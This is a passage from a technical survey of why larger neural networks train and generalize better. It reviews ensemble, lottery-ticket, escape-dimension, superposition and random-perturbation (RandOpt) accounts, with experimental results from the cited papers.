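One example used 400 points on a square. Points inside a small circle were labelled +1, and points outside it were labelled −1 except for a random 15%, so a perfect rule would be right about 90% of the time. The trained network fitted all 400 labels, including the misleading ones, and was 85% accurate on new points. The program split it into eight parts, each less accurate than the whole network, with accuracies between 79% and 82%. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.6. As a rough guide, the variance formula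 gives 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65, which means that averaging the eight parts reduces the variance by about a third compared with a single part.

Olson and colleagues repeated this with ten parts on real datasets from a public collection. The parts' errors usually had a low correlation. On a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, the correlation was about 0.25, and the whole network again did better than its best part. But on a dataset of Australian credit applications, the best part was on average 6% more accurate than the whole, although nobody could have identified that part without the test answers.

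This is the most direct measurement of the ensemble claim, but the method of splitting may have created some of the disagreement. Adding any function to one part and subtracting it from another leaves the whole network unchanged. The program checks the parts only on the training examples, so it can return parts that disagree on new examples for reasons unrelated to training. All the parts also share the same nine lower layers. The results show that these networks have a very redundant last layer, but they are weaker evidence that training produced eight or ten distinct models.

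### Several copies of one solution

Researchers can look for the copies directly in a simple enough network. *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (Liu and Tegmark, 2023), the paper behind the IAIFI research summary, trained networks with one input, *x*, and one hidden layer to compute *x*². Most used a smooth version of the ReLU unit, s(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The researchers trained 1,000 networks with two hidden units from different random starts. The losses formed several clusters, and in a network from the best cluster the two units were mirror images. The network computed

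v s(wx + b) + v s(−wx + b) + c.

Replacing *x* with −*x* only exchanges the first two terms, so the function is symmetric, as *x*² is. For small *x* it is approximately

[2v s(b) + c] + v s″(b) w² x²,

and training can make the bracket 0 and the coefficient of *x*² equal to 1. These successful pairs are Liu and Tegmark's "lottery tickets". A network with 10,000 hidden units contained many units with a mirror image, which suggests that it held many copies of this solution.

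Suppose a wide network contains *n* tickets with uncorrelated errors, and its output layer combines them in the best proportions. Each ticket's weight should then be proportional to 1/e², where e² is its squared error. For two tickets with squared errors of 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined squared error is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8. Using only the better ticket would give a squared error of 1, so including the worse one helps a little. With *n* equally good tickets, the squared error falls to e²/n. If the number of tickets grows in proportion to the width N, the loss should fall as 1/N, which it did between 10 and 50 hidden units.

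Liu and Tegmark also compared the loss of a network of width N with the loss the formula predicts for a pair of networks half as wide. A two-unit network did much better than the prediction for two one-unit networks, and a four-unit network did slightly better than the prediction for two two-unit networks. At widths 20 and 40, the actual and predicted losses were about equal. The units in narrow networks therefore combine in ways that averaging cannot match, but at larger widths, doubling the width helps about as much as averaging two separate networks.

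The predictions assumed uncorrelated errors, but Liu and Tegmark found that the errors of real tickets are highly correlated. They treat *n* as the number of independent tickets, which could be much smaller than the number of copies. They have since added a note that "the theory in this paper is questionable" but that the experimental results stand. On some other tasks, the loss stopped falling as the networks grew, which they attribute to a bias that the tickets shared. The experiments show that one network can contain several copies of a solution and improve at the rate expected from averaging, but they don't show that the copies' errors are independent enough to explain that rate.

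### Layers of language models

The layers of a transformer also add their outputs to a running total, so the layers of a language model could act as an ensemble. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compared this possibility with two alternatives. In one, each layer builds a more abstract description from the layer below. In the other, the layers take small steps along a smooth path.

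In measurements of the Pythia language models, the first and last layers turned the running total sharply, while most middle layers turned it by similar small angles. In one model, this pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. Layers in deeper models made smaller turns, with an average angle roughly proportional to 1/depth, which doesn't fit the idea that each extra layer adds a new level of abstraction. Neighbouring layers changed the total in only weakly related directions, which doesn't fit the idea that it follows a smooth path.

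Averaging also predicts how the loss should depend on the number of layers, ℓ. If each layer contributes an error of size 1/ℓ and the errors are independent, they add up to about √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so this part of it should fall as 1/ℓ. The researchers fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla language models with the formula

L = c₁/m^a + c₂/ℓ^b + c₃/D^c + L₀,

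where *m* is the width, D is the amount of training data and L₀ is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are. They found *b* = 1.2 ± 0.3, consistent with averaging.

Liu and colleagues helped distinguish averaging from a smooth path by training small residual networks, with 6 to 48 layers, to imitate random 128-layer networks. When the imitated network had the same weights in every layer, so that it followed a smooth path, the loss eventually fell as about 1/ℓ³, where ℓ is the number of layers in the trained network. When the imitated network's layers were unrelated, the loss fell as about 1/ℓ, and the trained layers behaved much like the middle layers of Pythia.

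This is the best evidence that large language models average out errors, but it's indirect. Liu and colleagues say they can't exclude other mechanisms with the same signature. Correlated errors would also leave some loss that extra layers can't remove, and the fit could count that loss as part of L₀.

The layers do not form a single ensemble either. When a Pythia model completed "The Space Needle is in downtown", an earlier group of layers retrieved information about the Space Needle and a later group extracted "Seattle". Averaging could happen only within each group. Liu and colleagues consider such averaging an inefficient use of depth, since doubling the number of layers only halves one part of the loss.

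### One wide network or many small ones

If a wide network averages many submodels, it should do about as well as an ensemble of smaller networks with the same total size. In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) trained 20 networks of each size to tell odd digits from even ones. Beyond the size needed to fit the training data, a single network's error kept falling slowly as the network grew. But averaging the 20 networks gave a nearly constant error, so most of the benefit of extra size came from reducing the variation between random starts.

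Their theory predicts that this variation in the output is proportional to N^(−1/4), where N is now the number of weights, and that the extra error it causes is proportional to N^(−1/2). The measurements agreed fairly well. To this extent, making a network larger has the same effect as averaging, which supports the ensemble claim.

However, real ensembles were more accurate than single wide networks. On CIFAR-10, single convolutional networks with 40 to 64 channels per layer were 67% to 72% accurate, and averaging the outputs of 20 of them gave about 80.6%. The best single networks had 1,280 channels per layer and reached about 77.5%. The number of weights between two convolutional layers grows with the square of the number of channels, so 20 networks with 64 channels have only about a twentieth as many of these weights as one network with 1,280.

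Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, found that an ensemble can also outperform a single network of the same total size. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet-28-10 was 80.6% accurate, while an ensemble of 16 thinner networks with the same total number of weights reached 82.5%. They found similar results for other datasets and architectures when the total number of weights was large enough.

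With random features the result is reversed. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, studied models that train only the output weights, with a penalty on large weights. For K models with separate random features, the expected error is

bias² + variance/K.

Adding models of the same size always helps. But splitting a fixed total number of features among more models makes each one smaller, which raises the error more than averaging lowers it. One large model provably has the lowest error when the penalty is set to its best value, assuming the features behave statistically like Gaussian variables. Splitting raises the error only slightly as long as each model has more features than there are training examples.

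*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without that assumption. It considers models with enough random features to fit the training data exactly and no penalty on the weights. An average of infinitely many such models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. When the number of features is finite, an ensemble and a single model with the same total number are very likely to make nearly the same predictions.

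For random features, the ensemble claim is close to a theorem. Dern and colleagues also tested fully trained networks on 12,000 California house prices. The difference between a large ensemble and a single large network again shrank as the ensemble's members grew wider, though less sharply than with random features. They cite earlier work by Abe and colleagues, who found that the average prediction of several ResNets correlated strongly with the prediction of a single wider ResNet. However, the results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show that similar predictions do not guarantee equal accuracy.

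### Parts that train together

The main objection to the ensemble claim is that parts trained together are not independent models. The members of an ordinary ensemble are trained separately, whereas the parts of a single network are all trained on the error of the whole network, so one part need not learn what another has already learned.

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained ten networks separately and averaged their outputs. They compared this with training the sum of ten networks as a single model, in which the networks shared only the error signal. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100. The second row uses the linear approximation from lazy training.

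| Model | One network | Ten trained separately, then averaged | Ten trained as one sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10-4, only the last layer trained | 18.9% | 22.9% | 25.9% |
| ResNet-10-4, linear approximation | 31.9% | 38.3% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-34, fully trained | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-28-2, fully trained | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-28-10, fully trained | 81.5% | 84.7% | 81.8% (four networks) |

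With fixed features, training the sum of the networks jointly worked better than averaging networks trained separately. The ensemble's advantage in this setting comes mainly from having more features to combine, and joint training combines them more effectively. With fully trained networks, joint training lost nearly all of the ensemble's advantage, and in two of the three cases the sum did worse than a single network.

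Allen-Zhu and Li explain the difference with what they call multi-view data. A photograph of a car usually shows wheels and headlights, and either is enough to identify it. In a simplified version with two classes, each class has two such features, and 80% of the examples contain both features of their class, 10% contain only the first and 10% contain only the second. A network quickly learns one feature for each class, and its random starting weights determine which one. This is enough to classify 90% of the training examples. Those examples then produce almost no gradient, and the network memorizes the remaining 10% without learning the other feature. Its accuracy is 100% on the training examples but only 90% on new ones.

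Separately trained networks often learn different features of the same class, so their average can use more features than a single network does. If a class has two features and each network independently learns one of them with equal probability, the chance that ten networks all learn the same one is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. For certain two-layer convolutional networks, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that averaging a modest number of networks with error rates of about μ/2 reduces the error rate to at most μ/100.

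This gain differs from the one in the variance formula. The members succeed on different examples because they learned different things, not because they are noisy versions of the same model. In tests on artificial data without several views, averaging reduced the variation between networks but did not improve accuracy.

Another experiment supports this account. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a single ResNet-28-2 to reproduce the outputs of the ten-network ensemble, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 76.4% to 79.0%. One network can therefore learn most of the features the ensemble uses, but ordinary training doesn't require it to. The same method did not help models with fixed features, which cannot learn the ones they lack.

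The theory also suggests why joint training loses the advantage. Once one of the ten networks recognizes wheels and the sum classifies most cars correctly, the gradient almost disappears for all ten, so further training does little to teach any of them to recognize headlights. The parts of an ordinary wide network share their inputs and lower layers as well as the error signal, so they are probably even less independent than these ten.

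There is therefore good evidence against the objection for random features and lazy networks, where joint training keeps or improves on the benefits of averaging. For networks that learn features, the evidence mostly supports the objection, though these networks can still be highly redundant. Allen-Zhu and Li trained new networks on the output of an intermediate layer of a trained ResNet. The new networks reached 79.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with all 64 of the layer's channels and 76.9% with only eight, so a small part of the layer carried nearly enough information to do the whole task.

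## Whether larger networks succeed by holding more candidates

The usual argument that larger networks succeed by holding more candidate subnetworks assumes that one good subnetwork is enough for the whole network to succeed, and that subnetworks succeed or fail independently, like separate lottery tickets. Allen-Zhu and Li's jointly trained networks give reason to doubt independence. With a few more assumptions, researchers can derive a numerical prediction from the argument and test it.

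### The counting argument

Suppose a task needs at least *r* hidden units, and a network with exactly *r* units fails to learn it with probability p₀. A wider network contains N subnetworks of that size. If one good subnetwork is enough, the wide network can fail only when all N would have failed on their own. If their outcomes are also independent, then

P(failure) ≤ p₀ᴺ.

With p₀ = 0.9, *r* = 4 and a layer of eight units, there are 70 ways to choose four units, and 0.9⁷⁰ is about 0.0006. Doubling the width from four units to eight would therefore cut the failure rate from 90% to about 0.06%.

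But these 70 subnetworks overlap. Each unit belongs to 35 of them and has the same starting weights in all 35. If we count only subnetworks that share no units, the layer holds two, and the predicted failure rate is 0.9² = 0.81. Martinelli and colleagues describe several such ways of counting, and the table shows the results of four of them for this example.

| What counts as a separate ticket | Tickets in a layer of eight units | Predicted failure rate |
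|---|---|---|
| Every choice of half the connections (two inputs, one output) | 2.7 million | practically 0 |
| Every group of four units | 70 | 0.0006 |
| Every single unit | 8, of which four must succeed | 0.24 |
| Groups of four that share no units | 2 | 0.81 |

The third row assumes that each unit independently finds one of the four features needed to solve the task. A four-unit network succeeds one time in ten, so each unit must succeed with probability 0.1^(1/4), or 0.56. The wide network fails if fewer than four of its eight units succeed.

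The XOR experiment in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, where *r* is 2, allows a quick check. Its two-unit networks failed to separate the answers 50.9% of the time.

| Hidden units | Pairs of units | Predicted failure, all pairs independent | Predicted failure, single units independent | Predicted failure, disjoint pairs | Measured failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1.7% | 8.3% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
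| 6 | 15 | 0.004% | 1.1% | 13.2% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 28 | under 0.000001% | 0.13% | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 45 | practically 0 | 0.01% | 3.4% | 1.5% |

Counting every pair is off by a factor of more than ten with four units and by many orders of magnitude with ten units, but counting only disjoint pairs is accurate to within about a factor of two.

Martinelli and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger test. They trained networks with four to seven hidden units to reproduce the outputs of a target network with four, using 4,000 random starts at each width. A run succeeded only if its loss fell below 10⁻²⁵, which in practice means an exact solution. The failure rate fell with width, but far more slowly than it would if every group of four units were an independent ticket. The failure rate lay between the predictions for disjoint groups and for single units. The decline may even be slower than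 exponential, though four widths are too few to tell.

Overlap could also be an advantage. A commenter on LessWrong argues in *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis* that SGD searches many candidate circuits in parallel and reuses the computations they share, which would make it exponentially faster than testing the candidates one at a time. Sharing does save computation, but a shared unit can have only one set of weights at a time, so it can't meet the needs of two circuits that require different weights. There are therefore far fewer separate attempts than overlapping circuits.

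### Adding units to a winning start

Placing a known winner in a larger network can directly test the premise that one good subnetwork is enough. Martinelli and colleagues trained 100 four-unit networks from random starts on another target with four hidden units, and seven learned it exactly. They then added one to three units with new random weights to those seven starts and trained each combination from 30 different draws. With one added unit, only about 65% of the runs succeeded. The winning start seems to have helped a great deal, since random four-unit starts succeeded only 7% of the time, but it did not guarantee success.

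An added unit can disrupt a ticket because gradient descent adjusts every weight according to the error of the whole network. Suppose the correct output for an example is 1 and the ticket alone gives 0.2. If the ticket were trained alone, its error would be −0.8, so training would raise its output. If an added unit contributes 1.1, the total is 1.3, and training lowers the ticket's output instead. For the network to succeed, the ticket has to reach a solution and the other weights have to end up at values that don't disrupt it.

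Martinelli and colleagues think this also explains why the lottery ticket hypothesis can be true while the conjecture fails. Pruning removes weights that ended training close to zero, so it finds tickets in networks where the weights outside the ticket had already become harmless, a condition the conjecture leaves out.

In *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?*, Kokotajlo (2020) reasoned that the ticket at the start of training and the ticket at the end must be the same, because researchers find the starting ticket by resetting the trained one. Otherwise, training would have to destroy the first ticket and build another in exactly the same place. Daniel Filan replied that this probably does happen, since a ticket's weights change in response to the rest of the network, whose weights are of similar size. Kokotajlo later added doubts to the post because of Filan's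 replies.

Martinelli and colleagues then tested tickets in a more practical network, the Conv-6 image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They found tickets by repeated pruning, restored a random half of the deleted connections, and chose starting values for the restored weights that would do as much damage as possible. To do this, they minimized the cosine between the ticket's gradient at the first step when trained alone and its gradient at that step with the restored weights present. A cosine of −1 means that the first step moves the ticket in the opposite direction from the one it would take alone. They then trained the network normally.

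The harmful weights lowered the trained network's accuracy at almost every level of pruning, although it remained more accurate than equally sparse networks with random masks. In the most heavily pruned networks, the harmful weights improved accuracy, probably because so many weights were added. For example, restoring half of the removed weights to a ticket with 5% of the original weights makes the network more than ten times larger. The search could also make the restored weights unusually large, which might itself have disturbed training.

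The restored weights did no harm when the researchers gave them ordinary random values. These networks performed slightly better than the tickets they came from, averaged over broad ranges of sparsity. This matters for the golden ticket view because in practice a ticket sits among random weights, not weights chosen to disrupt it. Martinelli and colleagues answer that one counterexample refutes a general rule, and that robustness to random weights does not show that the lottery mechanism is operating.

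Random additions spoiled about a third of the runs when success required an exact solution, but did no damage in an image classifier, where many different settings of the weights give good accuracy. These results are compatible with the weaker premise that a winning ticket makes success likely, but that premise doesn't justify the formula p₀ᴺ, which also requires independence. The researchers attribute the classifier's slight gain in accuracy to the extra capacity, so the restored weights probably contributed to its answers along with the ticket.

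### Escape dimensions

Martinelli and colleagues explain the benefit of width differently. They picture the loss as the height of a landscape with one horizontal dimension for each weight. Gradient descent can get stuck at a local minimum, a point from which every small step leads upwards, even if there are lower points elsewhere. A saddle is a level point from which at least one direction leads down. Adding a unit adds dimensions to the landscape, and some of these, which the researchers call escape dimensions, can turn a local minimum into a saddle.

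Suppose each hidden unit squares its weighted sum of the inputs, and the network also has an adjustable constant. The target is 2x₁² + x₂², where the inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. With one hidden unit, the network's best fit is 2x₁² plus a constant, which has an average squared error of 2. Giving x₂ a small weight as well adds a term in x₁x₂, which the target lacks, so the error rises.

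Now replace the unit with two copies that each have half of its output weight. The network computes the same function as before, but the copies can tilt in opposite directions:

(x₁ + 0.1x₂)² + (x₁ − 0.1x₂)² = 2x₁² + 0.02x₂².

The x₁x₂ terms cancel, and a small amount of the missing x₂² term appears. After the constant adjusts, the error is about 1.92, and further tilting lowers it. A single unit could not make this change in any direction.

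In general, we can split a unit with incoming weights *w* and output weight *a* into two copies with output weights γa and (1 − γ)a. If we move the copies' incoming weights by (1 − γ)δ and −γδ, their first-order effects on the output cancel. For small δ, the loss changes by about

½ γ(1 − γ) δᵀBδ, where B is the average of e(x) a φ″(w · x) xxᵀ.

Here e(x) is the rate at which the loss changes with the network's output for input x, and φ″ measures the curvature of the unit's response. If δᵀBδ is negative for some δ, splitting the unit evenly creates a direction in which the loss decreases. If δᵀBδ is positive for every nonzero δ, an even split gives another local minimum, but a split in which one copy has a negative share creates a direction in which the loss decreases.

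Fukumizu and Amari proved the main theorems in 2000 for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Each critical point of a small network, where the loss has zero gradient, corresponds to a continuous set of critical points in every wider network, one for each way of splitting a unit. Martinelli and colleagues summarize the second theorem as a result that every local minimum becomes a saddle, but they use "saddle" loosely, for a set that may still contain stretches of local minima. Petzka and Sminchisescu extended the results to deeper networks in 2021.

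To show an escape from a local minimum, Martinelli and colleagues trained a network with three smooth hidden units to imitate a target network with four. The three-unit network settled at a minimum with a squared error of about 10⁻⁴. They then returned to the same starting weights, split the third unit into two nearly identical copies, and trained again. The four-unit network followed almost the same path and slowed down at about the same loss. There, the tiny difference between the copies grew, and all four units reached the target's weights.

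Three units may have been too few to represent a four-unit target, so this example does not distinguish escaping a trap from having enough capacity. The researchers' second example separates the two better, because a four-unit network got stuck at a local minimum even though it had enough units to match the target exactly. With a fifth unit it escaped to a lower loss, but ended at another local minimum. An escape dimension therefore leads to a lower loss, but not necessarily the lowest, and the researchers say there is no way to determine how many extra units a network will need.

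The theorems also have a gap for ReLU units, whose response consists of two straight pieces. Their φ″ is zero except at the point where the unit switches on, so the formula above doesn't apply directly. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, starting from a certain type of local minimum, some ways of duplicating a unit create no escape route. Nearly flat saddles can also slow training until it effectively stops.

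Martinelli and colleagues add a counting argument based on formulas that Şimşek and colleagues published in 2021. The formulas count the families of perfect solutions and the families of saddles inherited from smaller networks. For a target that needs four units, a four-unit network has 24 families of perfect solutions and 51 of saddles, while an eight-unit network has 287,784 and 6,051. Doubling the width therefore raises the perfect solutions' share of these families from 32% to almost 98%.

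The researchers warn that this count can't be turned into a chance of success, because it ignores how large a region of starting weights leads to each solution. It also omits any local minima that splitting doesn't produce. Like the lottery argument, this account therefore relies on a number that grows very fast with width but has no proven link to how often training succeeds. Its advantage is that it doesn't treat overlapping subnetworks as separate attempts. The lottery argument implies specific failure rates, which turned out to be wrong, whereas escape dimensions imply only that failure should become rarer.

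### Single units as tickets

The claim that larger networks succeed by holding more candidates is more convincing when each ticket is a single hidden unit. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) studies a task similar to XOR, in which the examples form four clusters and a good solution has at least one hidden unit pointing towards each. Four units are enough if each starts in a different quarter of the plane. With random directions, the chance of this is 4!/4⁴, or 9%. With ten units, the chance that every quarter contains at least one is 78%. Extra units provide extra chances here because each has its own incoming weights.

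*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) gives the most thorough defence of this view. Its task is sparse parity, which works like a light with *n* switches, only *k* of them connected. Flipping any connected switch changes the light, and the network has to learn from examples which switches matter. XOR is the case with two switches, both connected. With 50 switches and four connected, there are 230,300 possible sets, and knowing three of the four connected switches doesn't help predict whether the light is on.

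Edelman and colleagues first prove a limit on what gradient descent can do. Let *r* be the number of weights, T the number of training steps, τ the size of the error in the gradients and δ a small probability. If

rT / (τ²δ) ≤ ½ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, then there is some set for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the first T steps are unaffected by which switches are connected. Reducing the gradient error to τ takes roughly 1/τ² examples. A network must therefore be large, train for a long time, have many examples or be lucky, and more of one can make up for less of another.

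Edelman and colleagues then show that a wider network can learn from less data. Each hidden unit starts with weights of 1 on *s* randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the rest. A unit is lucky if its *s* inputs include all *k* of the connected switches, which has a probability of roughly (s/n)ᵏ. The number of examples a lucky unit needs grows with s^(k−1), because a unit with more inputs has more irrelevant ones to rule out. For *n* = 100 and *k* = 4, reducing *s* from 50 to 10 makes lucky units about 600 times rarer but lets each learn from about 125 times fewer examples. A wide enough network will still contain some lucky units, and Edelman and colleagues prove that gradient descent can then solve the task.

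In about 200,000 training runs by Edelman and colleagues, with widths from 10 to 100,000, wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and learned in fewer steps. The researchers saw the same pattern with ordinary starting weights, though they have no proof for that case. Wider networks also usually did better on 16 real tabular datasets, but the researchers call this part preliminary.

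This strongly supports a version of the scale claim in which width works as a parallel search. At the start, however, a lucky unit is only in a good position to learn which inputs matter. It does not yet compute the answer, so training still has to shape it. Edelman and colleagues also cite a proof that training with fixed features, as in the lazy regime, needs about nᵏ examples to reach low error, however wide the network is.

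*Feature Purification* (2020) contains a similar theorem for tasks built from *d* separate features. With only slightly more than *d* hidden units (d^1.001 in the theorem), every feature has at least one unit whose random initial weights favour it strongly enough for the unit to learn it. Training then moves those weights away from their initial values and turns the unit into a detector for the feature.

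Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, analyses how such a unit wins. In a network with one hidden layer, a unit's incoming weights first turn towards a direction that is useful for the task. As they get close, the unit's strength (the length of its incoming weights times the length of its outgoing weights) grows roughly as

e^(g t cos δ),

where *t* is time, δ is the remaining angle, and *g* depends on the learning rate and the examples that switch the unit on. Suppose two units have cosines of 0.8 and 0.5. By the time gt reaches 10, the better-placed unit has grown e³, or about 20, times more than the other. It now does most of the work and reduces the error, which also shrinks the gradients for the slower unit.

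Pinson trained a network with 250 hidden units to separate photographs of planes and cats from those of cars and birds. With 200 images and very small starting weights, a unit's initial direction largely predicted its final strength, and merging the 250 units into 150 after training barely changed the loss. With more typically sized starting weights, merging units did change the loss, but directions early in training still predicted final strengths fairly well. With 2,000 images, the winning units stood out less clearly.

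Competition among units to learn the same direction supports the view that training selects among them, but contradicts the view that they are independent, since a unit loses partly because another has already reduced the error. If a task needs many directions, a network of the same width has fewer units competing for each one, so the relevant measure of width is the number of units per direction rather than the total number of subnetworks.

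Martinelli and colleagues object that these studies change the meaning of "ticket", which originally referred to a subnetwork. They also note that Pinson assumes that the starting weights are very small and that the set of examples switching each unit on stays fixed. Both objections limit how far the results apply. Still, in their own experiment, the prediction for independent units came much closer to the measured failure rates than the prediction for all subnetworks, though it still underestimated them.

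### The Game of Life

*It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life* (Springer and Kenyon, 2020) examines how much larger than the minimum a network needs to be, using a task with a known minimal solution. The task is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell is alive at the next step if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it is already alive and has exactly two. Otherwise it is dead.

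Write N for the number of live neighbours and C for the cell's own state, 1 or 0. With ReLU units, two 3×3 kernels can compute

A = max(0, N + 0.1C − 3) and B = max(0, N + C − 2),

and a third unit computes max(0, B − 10A). This gives 1 if the cell should be alive and 0 if not. For a dead cell with three live neighbours, A is 0 and B is 1, so the result is 1. With four live neighbours, A is 1 and B is 2, so the total is −8 and the unit outputs 0. Together with an output unit, the network has only 25 weights.

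Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of this size from random starts, on a million boards each. Only three (4.7%) learned the rule perfectly. With three times as many units in each hidden layer, more than half succeeded (60%, according to *Life Is Easier for Big Networks*). Networks needed about four times the minimal width to have an even chance of learning to predict two steps ahead, and 24 times the minimal width was not enough for three or more steps.

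The tripled network has six kernels in its first layer and three units in its second, so it contains 45 copies of the minimal design. If the copies were independent, 88% of the networks should have succeeded. If we count only the three copies that share no units, 13% should have succeeded. The measured rate again lies between these two predictions, but much closer to the higher one than it did for the XOR networks.

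Luck in the starting weights clearly mattered at the minimal size. When Springer and Kenyon flipped the sign of one random starting weight in a successful network and retrained it, the network failed about 20% of the time. With four to six flips, it failed more than half of the time. They see this as support for the lottery ticket hypothesis. But the training data also mattered. When 35% of the cells on the training boards were alive, 14% of the minimal networks succeeded, three times the earlier rate, although the networks held no more candidates than before.

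In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) obtained a far larger improvement by changing the type of hidden unit. They trained 16 minimal networks with each of several response functions.

| Hidden unit's response to its total *z* | Trainable numbers | Runs that learned the rule |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 25 | 0% |
| Tanh (an S-shaped curve) | 25 | 0% |
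| Leaky ReLU (a slight slope below zero) | 25 | 25% |
| SiLU (a smooth curve similar to ReLU) | 25 | 94% |
| Square, *z*² | 25 | 94% |

Units with a trainable quadratic response did best. In a separate test, all 128 networks that used them learned the rule, although these networks had a few more trainable parameters. The SiLU and square networks had exactly as many weights as the ReLU network, and so as many subnetworks. The minimal network was therefore hard to train mostly because ReLU units train poorly on this task, not because it had too few tickets. A defender of the scale claim could reply that the better units lower p₀, the failure rate of each ticket. That fits the formula, but it means that width was partly making up for a poor choice of unit.

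### How good the best ticket gets

On most practical tasks, tickets vary in quality, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as either winning or losing. The value of extra tickets then depends on how that quality is distributed, a point Abram Demski made in answer to Kokotajlo's question. Performance will improve only slowly with network size if very good tickets are extremely rare, but it will keep improving if the distribution has a long tail, with outstanding tickets appearing fairly often.

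If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 independent tickets is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to 2.7 for 200 tickets and only 3.9 for 10,000. If instead the chance that a ticket's quality exceeds *x* is 1/x², the best of N tickets is typically around √N, which is 10 for 100 tickets and 100 for 10,000.

The gain from a larger network also depends on how quickly the number of independent tickets grows. If it grew as fast as the number of subnetworks, networks could improve steadily with size even if ticket quality followed a bell curve. But the failure rates suggest that it grows only in proportion to width, in which case doubling the width adds very little unless the distribution of ticket quality has a long tail. Nobody has measured that distribution for a large model, so we can't predict from the lottery picture alone how much a larger model should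 improve.

### Less interference between features

Greater width could also lower the loss for reasons unrelated to the number of candidate subnetworks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the idea that a language model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions. A feature is anything the model represents, such as a topic or a grammatical role, and each one is a direction in a space of *m* dimensions. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so each feature interferes slightly with others.

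For two random directions in m dimensions, the average squared cosine is 1/m. With 1,000 dimensions it is 0.001, and with 2,000 it is 0.0005. Doubling the width therefore halves the average squared interference between two features, and the part of the loss that comes from interference should fall roughly as 1/m.

Liu and Tegmark's proposed error-averaging explanation also predicts a loss proportional to 1/width, so we cannot tell from the shape of the curve which explanation is right. The interference account applies to models that have trained successfully, whereas escape dimensions concern whether training gets stuck. The interference account would hold even if every random start were equally good.

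## Random variants of a trained language model

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) applied the golden ticket view literally, by picking and combining random candidates, but they started from pretrained language models. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually follow it with further training on tasks such as mathematics, but Gan and Isola replaced this second stage with random guessing.

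### The RandOpt method

Their method, RandOpt, has five steps:

1. Start from the trained weights θ and draw N lists of random numbers from a standard bell curve, with one number for each weight.
2. Make N variants of the model, θᵢ = θ + σᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is the *i*-th list and the noise size σᵢ is 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
3. Score every variant on 200 training examples of the task.
4. Keep the K variants with the highest scores.
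5. Give each new question to all K variants and return the most common answer.

The main experiments used N = 5,000 and K = 50. RandOpt computes no gradients, and no variant depends on another's score, so all 5,000 can run at the same time.

Gan and Isola tested models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Four of the seven tasks were mathematical: Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), GSM8K (school word problems), and MATH-500 and OlympiadBench (both competition problems). The other three were writing short programs (MBPP), putting shuffled sentences in order (ROCStories) and sorting chemical reactions into ten classes (USPTO).

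They compared RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two common algorithms for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They also compared it with evolution strategies, which also score noisy variants but combine all the scores into one small update and repeat this many times. Every method had the same amount of training computation. The table gives accuracy for instruction-tuned models.

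| Model and task | Original model | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.1% | 14.8% | 13.0% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Countdown | 10.0% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 79.8% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 85.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B, MATH-500 | 60.6% | 63.1% | 63.5% | 69.9% | 73.7% |
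| OLMo 3 7B, USPTO | 27.2% | 40.2% | 51.0% | 45.2% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 10.8% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 60.3% | 63.6% |

The comparison favours RandOpt because it generates 50 answers to each question, while the other methods in the table generate one. When Gan and Isola also applied voting over 50 answers to the other methods, all three reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo. On OlympiadBench with the same model, evolution strategies with voting scored 44.7% and RandOpt scored 35.4%.

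Running 50 models for every question takes a lot of compute, so Gan and Isola trained a single Qwen2.5 3B model on the 50 variants' answers. It scored 84.3% on GSM8K, compared with 87.1% for the variants' vote. A follow-up, MIT's *Iterative RandOpt*, repeats the procedure, starting from the new model.

### How common good variants are

For a model with score s(θ), Gan and Isola define the density of good variants as the probability that random noise improves the score by at least *m*:

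δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

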